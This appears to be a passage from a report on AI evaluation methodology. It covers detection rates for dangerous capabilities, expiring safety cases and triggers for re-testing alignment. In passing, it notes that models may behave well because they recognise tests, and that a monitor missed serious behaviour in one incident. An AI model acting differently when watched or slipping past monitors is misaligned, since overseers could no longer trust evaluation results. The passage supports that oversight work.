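Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a simple model of how late testers might discover that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and AI systems become one unit more dangerous at each step. At every level, the tests have a detection rate, which describes how readily they reveal a danger of that size. Once AI reaches the top of the scale, the chance that no test has revealed the crossing is:

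chance of a miss = exp(−total of detection rate × range of danger it covers)

The table compares tests that work equally well over the whole range with tests that become very weak above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder ones. The detection rates in the first column reproduce the published results.

| Detection rate above the threshold | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
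|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

In the last row, the tests cover one unit of danger at a rate of 0.5 and four units at 0.1. The total is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is about 0.4. The average delay is shorter than in the second row only because it leaves out the crossings the tests never found.

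Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and their steps measure AI progress rather than months. If one step were a doubling of the time horizon, a delay of 1.5 steps would be 5.4 months at the current pace. For a developer that re-tests every 4.2 months, the delay caused by weak tests would be longer than the interval between tests.

The simulation also shows why a shorter interval doesn't always help. It assumes that a test that has missed a danger will miss it again when repeated on a stronger model, so only tests of higher levels add information. A developer could run its old tests every week and still miss the crossing, so some of the money for frequent testing may be better spent on harder tests.

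Building only hard tests is also risky. Bova and colleagues found that if all the tests target the threshold and beyond, testers can't see AI approaching it. They would then have no margin to put into the formula. Developers need easier tests to measure how far a model is from the threshold and harder ones to detect that it has passed it.

### Safety cases that expire

A re-test interval applies to one test result, but a decision to release a model usually rests on several. A safety case is an argument that explains how those results together support the decision, so developers can also use it to state when each result stops being valid. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended safety cases for AI and called for research on when and how developers should update them after deployment.

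Much of that work remains to be done. *A Structured Approach* found that at most 10% of the 112 studies it reviewed link a safety case's claims to monitoring of the system in use. Its own templates have each safety case list the changes that would require a new check.

Engineers working on automated vehicles have a more developed version. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes how companies monitor indicators tied to the assumptions in their safety argument. Suppose the argument depends on a car braking too late for a pedestrian no more than once in a million encounters. If data from the road show a higher rate, the company has to revise the argument. New laws, standards and safety methods can also lead to a revision. According to the paper, the argument must never be invalid while the vehicles are in use, so the company has to set the indicators' thresholds low enough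 to act in time.

Cars have frequent small failures to count, but AI developers have no equivalent for catastrophes. They would therefore have to monitor a safety case's assumptions instead of the outcome. A case based on the worked example could state that it lapses if the best time horizon exceeds 22 hours, if the doubling time falls below 3.6 months, or if attackers can afford a larger token budget than the testers used. A developer can check each of these every month without repeating the whole evaluation.

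Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer state how long its safety case will remain valid and justify that period. They found no such justification in the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the model's documentation, the developer assumed that if one model stayed below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers also wanted the developer to state what behaviour would make the case invalid. Since one round of their review took three months, developers can't repeat a full review after every change. If developers listed the assumptions separately, reviewers could recheck only the ones that had changed.

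### Why alignment results have no formula

The formula needs a quantity that grows at a fairly steady rate and a level at which it becomes dangerous, and alignment results provide neither. A model's rate of misbehaviour may rise in one kind of situation and fall in another after the same update, as the differences between Anthropic's hacking exercise and its software tasks suggest. There is also no agreed rate below which a model is safe. Even one in a million could be too high if the model runs a billion times and a single failure could be catastrophic.

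Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators lacked even a theoretical way to measure a model's underlying tendencies. Testers can set up a situation in which the model could do harm apparently unobserved, but this can only provide evidence of misalignment, not of its absence, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Researchers have since learned to measure and change that recognition to some extent, but they can't yet use the results to predict when a good score will stop being valid.

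Trigger points are therefore more useful than dates here. A developer has reason to repeat an alignment evaluation when:

- it trains the model further, even if the model keeps its name
- customers start giving the model longer jobs, new tools or more access
- the model recognises tests more often than it did at the last evaluation
- the model, or one trained in a similar way, causes an incident
- researchers find a kind of situation that the old tests didn't cover

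A change in the behaviour that monitors record is another trigger for a re-test, and here the arithmetic of revalidation does carry over. Suppose a monitor has been flagging one job in 10,000 and the true rate doubles. About 16 flagged jobs are enough to detect a doubling, by the formula for the number of events a revalidation needs. It takes about 80,000 jobs to produce that many flags at the new rate of two in 10,000, and a popular model might complete those in a day. The monitor has to stay the same throughout, because a better one would also flag more jobs. An unchanged rate is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, since a monitor can miss the most serious behaviour, as Anthropic's did in the Mythos 5 incident.

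A developer may still want a fixed re-test date in case it misses these triggers. It could reasonably choose the date of its next capability evaluation, because a more capable model can do more harm with the same tendencies. But that date would be chosen for convenience, and passing it wouldn't mean the alignment result had just expired.
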